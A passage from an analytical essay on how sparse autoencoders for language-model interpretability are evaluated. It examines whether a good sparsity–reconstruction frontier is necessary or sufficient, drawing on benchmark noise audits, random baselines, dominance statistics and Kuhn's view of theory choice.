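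If comparisons allow width to vary, these results are a serious problem for the exclusion claim, because wide SAEs tend to dominate narrow ones of the same type. Researchers would have to dismiss the narrow SAEs even though they have less absorption. If comparisons hold width fixed, the problem goes away, but the frontier doesn't help researchers choose a width.

### Different sparsities

No single L0 is best for every task. Latents are usually easier to interpret at a low L0. A higher L0 improves reconstruction, reduces absorption and raises scores on RAVEL and TPP. Scores on SCR and probing with one latent tend to be highest at an intermediate L0. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 between 50 and 150 as a reasonable compromise.

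This seems to support the plurality claim. SAEs of one type and width that differ only in sparsity are normally all undominated, and they seem to suit different purposes. Someone who wants to read latents can choose a sparse SAE, while someone who wants to edit the network's knowledge of cities can choose a denser one.

But some of the variation may reflect a flaw in the sparsest SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that very sparse SAEs do worse on TPP and RAVEL because they have to pack several concepts into each latent, as the SAEs in the 50-feature toy model did when they had too few active latents. If they are right, an SAE with an L0 of 20 partly misrepresents the network, and having readable latents doesn't make up for that.

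The results of related metrics are also hard to reconcile. SCR and TPP are similar tests, yet SCR is usually best at an L0 between 20 and 200, while TPP improves beyond 400. It seems very unlikely that removing gender from a profession classifier requires a completely different decomposition of the network from removing dentists from a set of professions, so at least one of these results probably comes from the metric's design.

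A high L0 may not have to make an SAE's latents harder to interpret. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability* (2025) describes a hierarchical TopK SAE that learns to reconstruct activations with any number of active latents up to 128. The interpretability scores of ordinary TopK and BatchTopK SAEs tended to be lower at an L0 of 128 than at 32, but the hierarchical SAE's score was almost identical at both, and its explained variance stayed on the frontier.

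### Interpretability and steering

An obvious use for an interpretable latent is steering. An experimenter adds the latent's direction to the activations while the network generates text, which should push the text towards the concept the latent represents. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable latents are also better for steering.

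They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 latents each, covering five types (BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated and ReLU) at six sparsities (L0s from about 50 to 820) on three language models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). They scored each SAE's interpretability with SAEBench's automated test, averaged over 100 latents.

For steering, a language model rated the resulting text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: inclusion of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Wang and colleagues tried six steering strengths for each concept, chose the best using five instructions, and measured the score on five others.

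They compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every possible pair of SAEs and checks whether both scores put the same one ahead:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite orders}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Across all 4,005 pairs of SAEs, the correlation between interpretability and steering scores, corrected for ties, was 0.298. The more interpretable SAE was therefore also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% if the two scores were unrelated.

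The link was strongest among sparse SAEs:

| Approximate L0 | Rank correlation of interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 SAEs, and only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. The 15 SAEs also come from three language models, so some of that correlation might reflect differences between the models rather than between the SAEs.

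Many latents have little effect on a network's output, and Wang and colleagues suspected that this was distorting the comparison. They amplified each latent by a factor of ten, measured how much the network's confidence in its most likely next token changed, and selected the latents with the largest changes. Average steering scores roughly doubled, from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen-2.5-3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma-2-9B. The scores were still low, since the scale goes up to 2.

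After the selection, the reported correlation fell to −0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant among the latents that steer most effectively. Their calculation doesn't establish this, because it compares interpretability with each SAE's percentage improvement, not with its new steering score. Suppose one SAE's score improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and another's from 0.10 to 0.25. The first SAE scores higher before and after the selection, but it improves by 100% and the second by 150%. The correlation of −0.07 therefore shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from the selection, but not whether it predicts the final steering score.

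The first correlation alone shows that SAEBench's interpretability score is a weak guide to steering. But neither score measures reconstruction, so the study doesn't test the frontier directly.

### Separating the senses of a word

Minegishi and colleagues tested whether SAE types with better sparsity–reconstruction curves are also better at assigning different latents to different senses of a word. On layer 4 of GPT-2 small, ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, the reverse of their order in SAEBench's frontier results. They conclude that designs aimed at a better frontier do not necessarily separate meanings better.

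The evidence supports only the paper's cautious conclusion. Its TopK SAEs used 96, 192 or 384 latents per input, although the activations have only 768 entries, so the densest were hardly sparse. Smaller values of $k$ gave better recall, meaning the top latent was more often the same when the word's sense was the same. A comparison at equal L0 might therefore have narrowed or closed the gap. The paper is also inconsistent, since one appendix figure's caption ranks JumpReLU above both ReLU and TopK.

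F1 is an awkward measure here in any case. An SAE whose top latent for a word never changed would be right about the same-sense pairs, which are half of the test, and wrong about the rest. Its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.5}{1 + 0.5} \approx 0.67$$

without distinguishing any senses at all. An openly available GPT-2 SAE that Minegishi and colleagues tested scored 0.73, only a little higher. Its accuracy of 0.66 and recall of 0.94 imply that its top latent changed in just 38% of the pairs where the sense did. Open SAEs for Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B scored about 0.60, lower than the SAE that never distinguishes senses. The type with the highest F1 score may therefore not be the one that separates senses best.

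Some other results agree fairly well with the frontier. An SAE with a sparsity penalty beat one without it on every measure, so sparsity seems to help. Accuracy improved with width up to about 49,000 latents, then levelled off.

Minegishi and colleagues also report that SAEs on deeper layers had higher L0 and higher error but were better at assigning different latents to different senses of a word. This doesn't conflict with the frontier criterion, because SAEs on different layers describe different activations, and deeper layers may contain more information about which sense a word has.

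### Is a good curve necessary?

Given this disagreement, a natural fallback is that a good sparsity–reconstruction curve is required but isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues take roughly this position, calling the curve "necessary but not sufficient for evaluating SAEs". The frontier criterion combines the plurality claim, that being undominated is sufficient for legitimacy, with the exclusion claim, that it is necessary. The fallback gives up the plurality claim and keeps something like the exclusion claim.

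How much it keeps depends on what is supposed to be necessary. Read literally, the phrase is about evaluation, and means that researchers should always report the curve along with other metrics. This is sensible, since a fidelity score helps expose an SAE that avoids absorption only because few of its latents work. But a duty to report the curve isn't a reason to dismiss a dominated SAE.

Matryoshka SAEs are strong evidence against a stricter reading, that every good SAE must be undominated. Karvonen and colleagues don't seem to believe that reading themselves. They suggest that a large Matryoshka SAE with an L0 between 50 and 150 may perform well across a range of tasks, yet at some of those L0 values Matryoshka SAEs rank fifth out of seven on loss recovered.

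The most plausible reading of the criterion is that a good SAE must be close to the frontier. A Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 40 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, compared with 28% for BatchTopK, so its error is about 7% higher. A cutoff of, say, 10% above the best error would keep the Matryoshka SAE and exclude SAEs that reconstruct very badly.

This version loses much of the appeal of dominance, because people have to agree on a margin, which means deciding how much accuracy to give up for benefits that neither score measures. A researcher who cares about absorption might accept an error 20% above the best, while one who wants to replace activations with their reconstructions might accept almost no extra error.

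No reasonable margin keeps the correct dictionary at every sparsity, either. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed too few active latents in their 50-feature toy model, the ground-truth dictionary had a far higher error than the SAE with mixed latents. A margin wide enough to keep the correct dictionary would also have kept many bad ones. Closeness to the frontier is a useful requirement only if the comparison includes L0s high enough for the correct dictionary to reconstruct well, and nobody knows exactly how high that is for a language model.

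### Disagreement about the best and disagreement about the dominated

Metrics can disagree in ways that don't matter to the exclusion claim. Suppose a researcher trains BatchTopK SAEs of the same width at L0s of 20, 80 and 400. The interpretability score will probably be highest at 20 and TPP at 400, so the metrics disagree about which SAE is best. But none of the three dominates another, and the exclusion claim doesn't apply to any of them. A defender of the plurality claim would expect this disagreement.

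Another metric counts against the exclusion claim only when it ranks an SAE above one that dominates it on sparsity and reconstruction. This happens with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at an L0 of 40, and with Gated and p-anneal SAEs when the metric is absorption. It also happens with a wide and a narrow SAE of the same type, but only if the sparsity–reconstruction comparison ignores width.

A low correlation between two rankings doesn't distinguish these cases. Of the 4,005 pairs in the study by Wang and colleagues, 2,700 pair SAEs for different language models, so the two SAEs aren't competing descriptions of the same thing. Only 180 pairs share both a language model and a target L0. The overall correlation of 0.298 could therefore occur whether the rankings agree completely or disagree completely about which SAEs are dominated. A better test would count how often each of the other metrics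 reverses the order in pairs where one SAE dominates the other.

SAEBench's results suggest that such a count would find few reversals between ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs at the same width and a low L0, because ReLU SAEs are far behind on fidelity and also do worse on most other metrics. Reversals should be much more common among SAE types with similar curves. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found a similar pattern among the metrics it audited, whose rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 for very different SAEs but only 0.08 for similar ones. A large gap behind the frontier is therefore a fairly good reason to expect an SAE to do badly on other metrics, but a small gap gives very little reason to expect this.

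## How much of the disagreement is measurement noise?

Two metrics can rank SAEs differently because they measure different things or because at least one is too noisy to rank those SAEs. Only the first kind of disagreement counts against the frontier criterion. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin's May 2026 audit of SAEBench, helps to tell the two apart. It covers probing (the original version and the one with 113 datasets), SCR, TPP, automated interpretability and RAVEL. It leaves out unlearning, which needs chat models, and absorption, which Chanin treats as a test for one specific fault rather than a general measure of quality.

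### One SAE, measured five times

The first test repeats each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which has about 65,000 latents, and changes only the random seed. Any spread in the scores is therefore noise in the metric.

From the standard deviation $s$ of the five scores, Chanin works out how far apart two SAEs must score before the difference means anything. If an experimenter scores each SAE once, the difference between two equally good SAEs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt2$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, the 95% threshold uses a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom:

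$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with one latent, original version | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 0.025 | about 0.04 |
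| TPP, 50 latents zeroed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

At its usual setting of 10 latents, TPP has a threshold larger than the score itself, so we can learn almost nothing from a single TPP result there. SCR is noisy too, but noise doesn't explain the 30–40% lead that Karvonen and colleagues report for Matryoshka SAEs on it. With 20 latents zeroed, the Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.26, and 30% of that is about 0.08, well above the threshold of about 0.03.

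RAVEL's stable score is a little misleading because it averages two less stable success rates. Across the five runs, the rates for changing the chosen fact and for preserving the others have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while their average has one of only 0.001. The variations must almost cancel, presumably because a run with more forceful edits changes the chosen fact more often but also disturbs the others more often.

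These thresholds are also too low for comparing SAE designs, because retraining an SAE changes its scores. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) trained its SAEs with five seeds. In one setting the standard deviation was 0.009 on RAVEL and 0.004 on single-latent probing with 113 datasets, compared with 0.001 on both for the fixed Gemma Scope SAE. By the same formula, the threshold for two designs trained once each would be about 0.035 on RAVEL. SAEBench has one SAE for each combination of type, width and sparsity setting, so a lead that holds at several sparsities deserves more trust than a lead at only one.

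### Similar SAEs, trained three times

For the second test, Chanin trained two sets of SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and scored them repeatedly during training. The first set is deliberately varied, with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs at L0s of 50 and 100. The second contains four Matryoshka variants, all with an L0 of 100, that differ only in how many smaller groups of latents (one to four) are each trained to reconstruct the activation on their own at each training step. Chanin trained each of these four variants three times with different seeds.

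The second set resembles the comparisons researchers usually make when they adjust a design. For each of 34 scores, many of them one metric at different settings, Chanin split the variance into three parts and computed

$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

Here $V_{\text{variant}}$ comes from differences between the four variants, and the other two terms come from training seeds and from fluctuation during a run. Noise alone would push the share above 0.20 less than once in a thousand times. The share exceeds 0.20 for only 7 of the 34 scores. Three of these, with shares of 0.25 to 0.27, are RAVEL, one-latent probing on 113 datasets, and five-latent probing on the same datasets.

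The audit describes the remaining four as core reconstruction metrics, but one of them, the share of latents that ever fire (0.78), doesn't measure reconstruction. The other three, squared error, explained variance and the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction (0.39 to 0.40), are nearly the same measurement. The scores that test the network's predictions on reconstructed activations fall short, at 0.16 and 0.12. So squared error separates these variants reliably, but fidelity to the network's output does not.

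On nine scores, including SCR and TPP at their usual settings, a different variant ranks best on each of the three seeds. This is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because choosing among the four variants at random would give three different winners 38% of the time. Chanin offers the result only as an illustration.

One pair of scores shows what a real conflict might look like. On every seed, the variant with one smaller group has the lower squared error, while the variant with two groups does better when probed with five latents on 113 datasets. Both have the same width and L0, so the first variant dominates the second, and the exclusion claim rules out the variant that does better on probing. The evidence is thin, because if a score ranked the two variants at random, the same one would come out ahead on every seed one time in sixteen, and there are 34 scores.

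The TPP and SCR metrics fall during training for all four SAEs in the varied set when 50 or more latents are zeroed. At the usual 10 latents, SCR also falls for both BatchTopK SAEs. Chanin takes this as a sign that the metrics are faulty, on the principle that a good metric should rise as an SAE trains.

That principle is questionable because absorption also gets worse with training. In one setting tested by Ghosh and colleagues, the absorption score (higher is better) fell from 0.89 after 5 million tokens to 0.66 after 500 million, though those SAEs used about 2,000 latents per input and so were hardly sparse. Absorption spreads a concept over more latents, which should make the concept harder to remove, so some of the fall in SCR could be real. SCR at 10 latents did not fall for the Matryoshka SAE with an L0 of 50, which fits this explanation.

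### What the correlations between metrics show

Chanin also ranked the SAEs in each set by every score that distinguished them at all. The average rank correlation between pairs of scores was +0.44 for the varied set and +0.08 for the similar one.

It is tempting to read +0.08 as proof that the metrics measure unrelated things. But two noisy metrics can't agree with each other much better than each agrees with itself. A standard approximation is

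$$r_{\text{observed}} \approx r_{\text{true}}\,\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of each metric with a repeat of itself. If two metrics measured exactly the same quality but each had a self-correlation of 0.2, their observed correlation would be about 0.2.

The audit reports how consistently each score ranks the four similar variants across training seeds. Excluding the six scores for reconstruction, prediction and live latents, the remaining 28 have an average self-correlation of 0.09, and 15 of those self-correlations are negative. This average is only roughly comparable to the +0.08 correlation between metrics, which covers a different selection of scores. Still, with rankings this inconsistent, we would expect a correlation that low even if every metric measured the same underlying quality. For similar SAEs, the low correlation is therefore no evidence that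 the criteria either conflict or agree.

Noise explains less of the disagreement in the varied set. There, the audit divides the spread among the four SAEs by the variation from one checkpoint to the next. The ratio is about 14 for squared error, 5 to 7 for probing on 113 datasets, 2.6 for RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Most of these metrics can detect real differences between the SAEs, so a correlation well below 1 probably means that they measure different properties.

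However, much of that disagreement is irrelevant to dominance. Only two of the six pairs among the four SAEs compare a BatchTopK SAE with a Matryoshka SAE at the same L0. In the other four pairs, normally neither SAE dominates. Several of the scores are also nearly copies of one another, which inflates the average.

### A perfect dictionary that loses

A metric can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing, so the third test uses synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*, where the true features are known. Chanin trained 35 SAEs, of five types at seven sparsities, and built a perfect one from the 4,096 most common true directions. Synthetic versions of probing, TPP and SCR use true features, or simple combinations such as "feature 12 or feature 123", as labelled concepts. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so this test can't check them.

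The table gives each metric's rank correlation, across the 35 trained SAEs, with how closely the latents' directions match true features and with how accurately the latents fire.

| Metric | Correlation with directions | Correlation with firing |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features, 16 latents | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| Probing for combinations, 16 latents | +0.87 | +0.51 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | −0.03 | −0.69 |
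| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents zeroed | −0.64 | −0.42 |

Probing scores track the truth reasonably well. Oddly, they track the true directions better than they track firing, even though probing ignores directions. This is probably because a probing classifier sets its own threshold, so a latent can fire too often without lowering the score, as is also the case with the direction measure. But probing does little to distinguish between good SAEs. Its accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for nearly every trained SAE, while their agreement with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

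TPP at its usual setting has no relation to the directions, and SAEs that fire less accurately tend to score higher on it.

SCR is harder to judge. At its usual setting it tracks the true directions better than single-feature probing does, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs score higher than the perfect one. A plausible reason is that the perfect SAE stores the unwanted feature in one or two latents, so zeroing ten also removes eight or nine that belong to other features. Zeroing a fixed number of latents would then penalise an SAE for storing a feature in only a few, and zeroing more would increase the penalty, which is consistent with the negative correlation at 500.

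SCR's validity also depends on details unrelated to the SAE. In a version of the test that included the perfect SAE and deliberately damaged ones, raising the classifier's training batch size from 16 to 64 lowered SCR's correlation with the true directions from 0.79 to 0.54. Across variants of the synthetic data, the correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, although each variant had only five trained SAEs.

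Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. No one seems to have published a rebuttal, but researchers have been slow to stop. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* still computed both in November 2026.

### What is left of Matryoshka's advantage

Matryoshka SAEs were the strongest case against the exclusion claim, because BatchTopK SAEs dominate them on sparsity and reconstruction but do worse on several other metrics. The audit divides those other metrics as follows.

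| Metric | Matryoshka SAEs in SAEBench | Result of the audit |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | best | passes, if researchers use the combined score |
| Probing | best or close to best | the 113-dataset version passes; the original is noisier |
| SCR | best | fails |
| TPP | best | fails |
| Absorption | best | not examined |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* similarly accepts the case against SCR and TPP, but notes that Matryoshka SAEs still do better on absorption and RAVEL. It advises keeping the individual measurements with their uncertainty instead of relying on an overall ranking.

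The case against the exclusion claim survives, but it now rests on two metrics, absorption and RAVEL, rather than the four that had seemed to support it. Absorption is now the main evidence. No one has measured how much it varies with reseeding, but noise is unlikely to explain a rate of 0.49 against 0.05. An audit by someone else would be useful, because Chanin also led the work that introduced the metric. RAVEL gives independent support, although a lead on it has to be larger to count than the thresholds for a fixed SAE suggest.

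### SAEs with random parts

Another way to test a metric is to apply it to an SAE that has been prevented from learning properly. In February 2026, Korznikov and colleagues built three such baselines:

- With a frozen decoder, the directions are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, while the encoder learns freely.
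- With a frozen encoder, the encoder's weights stay random, and the SAE learns only its firing thresholds and its directions.

The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, averaged over three seeds.

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
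| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the trained one 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs and that good scores on the standard metrics are therefore not enough to show that an SAE has found meaningful features.

The claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, because the headline figures use the best baseline for each metric, and no single baseline does as well as the SAEs on all of them. Over two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. In two of those three layers, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on RAVEL, about what an edit with no effect would score, so there was little difference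 to measure between the methods there.

The soft-frozen baseline is also less random than it sounds. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction $r$ is almost perpendicular to any given feature $v$. Training can therefore move the latent to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,v$$

which keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and has one of about 0.6 with the feature. Its encoder can meanwhile learn to fire at exactly the right times, and interpretability and probing scores depend on nothing else. Only the frozen encoder tests whether random firing patterns look interpretable, and there about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

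When Chanin randomised both the encoder and decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE and matched the original's L0, interpretability fell from 0.79 to 0.69, roughly the score a judge would get by always answering "no". The probing score on 113 datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.75. The metrics can therefore detect a wholly random SAE, but they are much worse at detecting one that fires sensibly despite having poor directions.

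Whether an SAE measurably outperforms random directions can depend on the test. *SAE-Audit* (2026) used an SAE to study clinical-trial protocols. A classifier using the SAE's latents was only 1.8 percentage points better than one using random directions at predicting whether trials would be completed, which is within the margin of error. But when the task was to find a single latent for each labelled attribute, the SAE's F1 score was 0.18 higher, a clear difference.

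Explained variance separated trained SAEs from the baselines in all 30 comparisons. At equal width and L0, the frontier therefore excludes every baseline, including the soft-frozen SAE that would pass on RAVEL. This supports the exclusion claim.

The same study's synthetic results give less support to the plurality claim. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present at once, and the SAEs had the matching width and L0. When a few features were common and many were rare, all four SAE types tested explained about 71% of the variance, which puts them nearly level on the frontier. But TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered 7–9%.

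When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and BatchTopK recovered 3 out of 3,200. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's stricter limit on active latents. They don't expect the advantage to carry over to real networks, where frozen TopK SAEs were again competitive with trained ones.

They then ran the same four types on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, with results that are awkward for Matryoshka SAEs:

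| Type, L0 of 20 | Explained variance | Average similarity of each true feature to its nearest latent |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 |

The SAE types rank in the same order on reconstruction and recovery, with Matryoshka SAEs last on both. *SynthSAEBench* itself found that they recover features best. The two studies used different training settings and different measures of recovery. This one averages over every true feature, including thousands of rare ones the SAE has no room for, whereas *SynthSAEBench* averages over latents. Until someone reconciles the two results, the synthetic evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is weaker than it first appeared.

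### What averages over latents miss

In October 2026, Zhang and Wang made a different complaint, that existing metrics weight all latents equally even though a few account for a disproportionate share of the activation. Across their SAEs, the ten latents that fire most often supply a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs over 30%. They want latents to match concepts one to one, in what they call a basis of "atomic interpretable units", and this goal suffers most when those few latents are hard to interpret.

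The ranking test DAME gave lower scores to the quarter of latents with the largest share of activation. The gap was significant for five of seven SAE types and absent for Gated and JumpReLU, possibly because those SAEs ended up much less sparse. In the median SAE, latents in that quarter also had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent. Loss recovered and L0 can't reveal either problem, and averaging an interpretability score over random latents partly hides the low scores.

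Their sparser SAEs also concentrated more of the activation in a few latents. A lower L0 on the frontier is supposed to mean a simpler description, but if an SAE lowers L0 partly by relying heavily on a few latents, some of that reduction doesn't make the description clearer.

DAME has noise of its own. It asks 20 questions about each of 20 latents in each quarter, or 400 questions. At an accuracy of about 62%, sampling error alone is

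$$\sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{400}} \approx 0.024$$

That is as large as the average gap of 2.3 percentage points between the top quarter and the rest. The pattern is convincing over more than 600 SAEs, and a separate check on synthetic data, which didn't use a language model as judge, supported it. But the test can't reliably distinguish an SAE that has the problem from one that doesn't. Zhang and Wang also warn that better control of sparsity might reverse some of the differences between types. As with the audit, there seems to be no published reply.

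### Precision and validity

A measurement is precise if repeating it gives nearly the same result, and valid if it tracks what it is supposed to measure. Squared error is the most precise score in the audit. It put the four similar Matryoshka variants in the same order on all three training seeds, and it separated the varied set more clearly than any metric of interpretability or concept detection. (Some of that second result is automatic, since an SAE with 100 active latents will almost always have a lower error than one with 50.)

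This precision helps explain why researchers rely on the frontier. Someone who makes a small change to an SAE can see its effect on squared error after one training run, while the effect on SCR would be too small to distinguish from noise. A field that advances by small steps therefore risks improving mostly what it can measure precisely.

A precise metric isn't necessarily valid. TPP with 500 latents zeroed also ranks the similar variants almost identically on every seed, yet its score falls throughout training. The audit's summary table rates the validity of the reconstruction scores as high but gives no correlation to support this. The synthetic evidence is mixed. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor recovery in *SynthSAEBench*, while reconstruction and recovery agreed in the run by Korznikov and colleagues.

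Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and got reconstruction and interpretability scores broadly similar to those for trained models. In a later version of the paper, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, they found the same in many settings with several ways of randomising the weights. Low reconstruction error therefore shows that a dictionary describes the activations, but not that the network has learned anything worth describing.

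Repeatability may be more informative in this case. Gerasimov and colleagues found that SAEs on a random GPT-2 also had high interpretability scores, but their latents did not recur from one seed to the next. More seeds and datasets would make metrics like probing more precise, but they would not settle whether the Matryoshka variant with the fewest groups should be preferred for its lower squared error, because its error is already the lowest every time.

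## Does dominance still exclude anything when more metrics are added?

BatchTopK SAEs dominate Matryoshka SAEs on L0 and reconstruction error, but Matryoshka SAEs have much less absorption. A defender of the frontier criterion could keep the dominance rule and add absorption as a third metric, and then neither type would dominate the other. Karvonen and colleagues go some way in this direction in SAEBench, where they recommend training a new design at several sparsities and checking that it advances the frontier on the metrics a researcher is targeting. Under a full version of this fix, one dictionary would dominate another only if it were at least as good on every metric and better on at least one.

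### An added metric rescues dictionaries

Suppose dictionary Q is undominated on some list of metrics, and we add one more. For another dictionary P to dominate Q on the longer list, P must be at least as good as Q on every old metric. P can't be better on any of them, because it would then have dominated Q already. So P must tie with Q on every old metric and be better on the new one. Apart from such exact ties, an undominated dictionary stays undominated however many metrics we add.

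Unless two decompositions tie exactly on the existing metrics, adding a metric can only leave the frontier unchanged or enlarge it. B and E in the invented example tie in this way, so if B's latents had shorter descriptions than E's, adding description length as a metric would make B dominate E.

As added metrics enlarge the frontier, the exclusion claim is less likely to be wrong because it rules out fewer dictionaries. The plurality claim is harder to believe, because it counts more dictionaries as legitimate and its old counterexamples remain. For example, the SAE that used 5 latents where 11 features were present was undominated because it was so sparse. It would still be undominated if we added a score for recovering the true features, even though it would score very badly.

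Adding a metric that measures nothing can also stop a dictionary from being dominated. Suppose each dictionary in the invented example gets a random number as its third score. D, which B and E dominated, is no longer dominated if its number beats both of theirs, which happens one time in three. With six random scores, D remains dominated only if B or E beats it on all six, so about 97% of the time it is not dominated.

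Real metrics can likewise keep bad dictionaries from being dominated. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the fully trained SAE dominated the soft-frozen one, whose directions had to stay close to random, but scored 0.008 lower on RAVEL. Retraining alone can produce a larger gap than that, yet the trained SAE no longer dominates the soft-frozen one once RAVEL is included. Similarly, no other type of SAE in SAEBench would dominate ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 if single-latent probing were included, because the ReLU SAEs have a small lead on it.

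### How many dictionaries survive

Bentley, Kung, Schkolnick and Thompson (1978), in *On the Average Number of Maxima in a Set of Vectors and Applications*, studied how many items are undominated on average when their scores are independent and never tie. If $M(n,d)$ is that average for $n$ items with $d$ scores, then

$$M(n,1) = 1, \qquad M(n,d) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{M(k,\,d-1)}{k}$$

To see why, we sort the items from best to worst on the last score. Only the $k-1$ items ahead of the $k$th can dominate it. They all beat it on the last score, so it is undominated exactly when none of them beats it on all the other scores. Because the scores are independent, the first $k$ items are a random sample with respect to those other scores. On average, $M(k,d-1)$ of them are undominated on those scores, and the $k$th is as likely as any other to be one of them. The $k$th item is therefore undominated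 with probability $M(k,d-1)/k$, and summing over $k$ gives the formula.

| Number of independent scores | Undominated out of 40 | Undominated out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 10 | 18 |
| 4 | 17 | 39 |
| 5 | 24 | 67 |
| 8 | 36 | 150 |

SAEBench has eight metrics and just over 200 SAEs, but these cover two networks and three widths, so comparing only SAEs of the same network and width would involve closer to 40. If the eight scores were independent, about nine in ten of those would be undominated. This share falls slowly as more SAEs are added. Out of 1,200, about 615 would still be undominated, or just over half.

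Real scores aren't independent. When metrics tend to agree, fewer SAEs are undominated, and adding an exact copy of an existing metric changes nothing. If the eight metrics were four pairs of copies, 39 of the 200 SAEs would be undominated instead of 150. When metrics conflict, more SAEs are undominated. For example, L0 and error normally rank SAEs that differ only in sparsity in opposite orders, so none of them dominates another. The count for independent scores is therefore a reference point, not a prediction, although it may not be far off for similar SAEs, where the average correlation between metrics is 0.08.

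That low correlation is partly noise, and noise affects short and long lists of metrics differently. Suppose P is truly better than Q on every metric, but each measurement independently ranks them correctly only 90% of the time. P then appears to dominate Q 81% of the time with two metrics and 43% with eight. If P and Q are equally good and each comparison is random, one appears to dominate the other half the time with two metrics, but less than 1% of the time with eight. Dominance on noisy metrics therefore tends to exclude dictionaries that are no worse than their rivals when the list is short, and to keep worse ones when it is long.

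### Kuhn's conflicting values

Philosophers of science have discussed the similar problem of how scientists should choose between theories when each is better in some respects. In *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice* (1977), Kuhn lists five qualities of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. He argues that scientists can agree on all five and still reasonably choose differently, because the qualities are imprecise and often conflict.

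His example of imprecision is the simplicity of Copernicus's astronomy. Calculating a planet's position took about as much work with Copernicus's system as with Ptolemy's. But Copernicus needed only one circle per planet to explain the general pattern of its motion, while Ptolemy needed two. Researchers face the same ambiguity when they choose whether to measure a dictionary's simplicity by L0, by the number of latents that ever fire, or by description length.

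Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that we can always remove an ambiguity like this by splitting one criterion into two, but that this makes the criteria harder to weigh against each other. For dominance, splitting a criterion adds a metric, which enlarges the frontier.

The frontier criterion looks a lot like Kuhn's position. Okasha assumes that Kuhn would reject any procedure that prefers a theory scoring lower than a rival on all five qualities, which is a mild version of the exclusion claim. Kuhn lets scientists weigh the qualities differently when choosing among the remaining theories, but he doesn't say that every undominated theory is a good choice. An undominated option, like the invented dictionary at (40, 0.28), need not be the best under any fixed weights.

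### Arrow's theorem

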